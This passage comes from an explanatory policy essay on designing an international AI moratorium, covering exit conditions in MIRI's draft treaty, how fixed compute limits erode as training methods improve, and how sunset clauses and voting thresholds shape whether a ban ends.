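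Sanders had proposed a stricter ending rule in March 2026, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Even if Congress passed every safeguard the sponsors wanted, the moratorium would continue unless the law expressly ended it.

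Britain's plans are at a much earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to promote a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) outlines a compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The outline includes no end date or review date. This matters less than it would in a moratorium, because these continuing duties would not halt development.

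### Does MIRI's draft have an exit plan?

Some researchers who would rather supervise AI development closely than halt it say MIRI's draft has no exit plan. Defenders reply that the Executive Council provides one, because it could approve new development once researchers had made a credible case for safety. They add that its members would know far more by then than anyone drafting a treaty today.

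The critics answer that governments would then be running the supervised programme the critics had wanted from the start, but after a long delay. They also expect the delay to be partly wasted, because the draft restricts AI research and would keep safety researchers from studying more capable models. Defenders think the council could grant exceptions for safety experiments that need more computing power.

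MIRI's report does list conditions that governments might require before they lifted the restrictions:

- a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment;
- consensus among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

It adds that leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. But none of these conditions appear in Articles XIV and XV, so they would not bind the council.

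The draft therefore has a procedure for ending the ban but no standard for when to use it. Leaving the standard open is useful because a test written today might suit the wrong kind of AI. But it also lets either council member add new demands whenever the old ones have been met, as members of the International Whaling Commission did. A compromise would be to write the conditions into the agreement and let the council revise them at each three-year review. If the council could not agree, the existing conditions would remain in force.

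People disagree about exit plans partly because they disagree about how long safety research will take. MIRI's researchers think the halt might have to last for decades, and that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Anyone who expects the research to take decades has little reason to write detailed exit conditions now. The missing conditions are a serious fault to someone who thinks supervised work on stronger models could solve the problem within a few years.

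### Why a fixed limit changes over time

A limit on computing power becomes stricter over time if governments leave it unchanged. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies and universities can afford a training run above the limit, so the rule restricts people it did not affect at first. As training methods improve, each prohibited run would have produced a more useful model, so those who obey the rule give up more.

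It also protects less because better methods let developers build a given model with fewer operations. A model that once needed a prohibited training run can eventually be trained within the limit. MIRI's report uses a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given result fall by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a factor of about six.

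Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations when an agreement begins, which is 100 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. The model would fit under the limit after about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, and after 4.2 years at the threefold rate.

Enforcement would become harder too. MIRI would let people keep small clusters unmonitored, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, it performs about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year, so at first it would need 400 years to train the dangerous model.

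| Years after the agreement begins | Training time if methods improve sixfold a year | Training time if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 years | 400 years |
| 1 | 67 years | 133 years |
| 2 | 11 years | 44 years |
| 3 | 22 months | 15 years |
| 4 | Under 4 months | 5 years |
| 5 | 19 days | 20 months |

The calculation leaves out some practical obstacles, such as whether a small cluster has enough memory for a large model. It also leaves out improvements in chips, which would shorten the times further. The largest uncertainty is whether methods would keep improving at the same rate under an agreement. MIRI wants to restrict research on training methods to slow that improvement. If the restrictions cut it to 1.5 times a year, the dangerous model would stay above the limit for about 11 years.

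To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to lower the limits as methods improved. At the sixfold rate, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a fourteenth of one after three years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would then cover ordinary computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

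If every change to the agreement needed consensus and governments could not agree, the limit would become both more burdensome and less protective, and would no longer reflect the bargain they had made. Separate procedures for adjusting the limit and for ending the agreement would help. In MIRI's earlier draft, the head of the treaty organisation could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Most such emergencies would call for a lower limit, so without the expiry this power would tend to make the rules ever stricter.

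### A vote of 60 to 40

Suppose 100 governments limit AI for ten years. When the ten years are up, 60 think advanced AI is now safe enough to develop and 40 do not, and each votes accordingly.

Suppose 100 governments agree to limit AI, and ten years later 40 want to keep the limit and 60 want to end it. If the limit has a ten-year sunset clause, it ends, because 40 votes are too few to renew it by either a simple majority or three quarters of the votes. If the governments had instead adopted a ban that takes three quarters of the votes to lift, the ban would continue, because the 60 would be 15 votes short.

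The reverse split shows why the renewal threshold matters.

| Rule | 60 governments think AI is safe | 40 governments think AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause; renewal needs 51 votes | Ends | Renewed |
| Sunset clause; renewal needs 75 votes | Ends | Ends |
| Ban; lifting needs 75 votes | Stays | Stays |

With a three-quarters threshold, the default outcome occurs in both columns, as in the earlier fishing net example. Only the sunset clause with renewal by simple majority produces the outcome the majority wants each time.

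Following the majority is not necessarily the best rule, because a decision to end the ban may be harder to reverse than a decision to keep it. If governments keep the ban too long, people go without medicines and other benefits, and some die as a result, but governments can still lift the ban later. If they end it too early and someone builds a superintelligence that humans cannot control, governments may be unable to reverse the decision. This is a strong argument for continuing the ban by default, at least while safety remains highly uncertain.

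The argument is weaker if the ban would not hold. Votes count equally, but the ability to build advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries. If the United States or China was among the 60, it could withdraw or resume training, and its rivals would probably follow. The ban would then break down without the safeguards that governments might have attached to an agreed ending. Expiry would pose a similar danger to the 40, who could still restrict AI at home but could not protect themselves from a system built elsewhere.

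Governments could also make the ban easier to lift over time, as the Antarctic mining ban becomes easier to amend from 2048. An AI agreement might require 75 votes to lift the ban in year ten, 60 in year fifteen and 51 in year twenty. The 60 governments that want to lift it would then have to wait five more years, but would have less reason to leave the agreement in the meantime. The other 40 could use those years to persuade some of them to keep the ban, or to prepare for its end. Developers could also prepare for year fifteen, as they would for an expiry date, although the ban would stay in force if even one of the 60 governments changed its mind.
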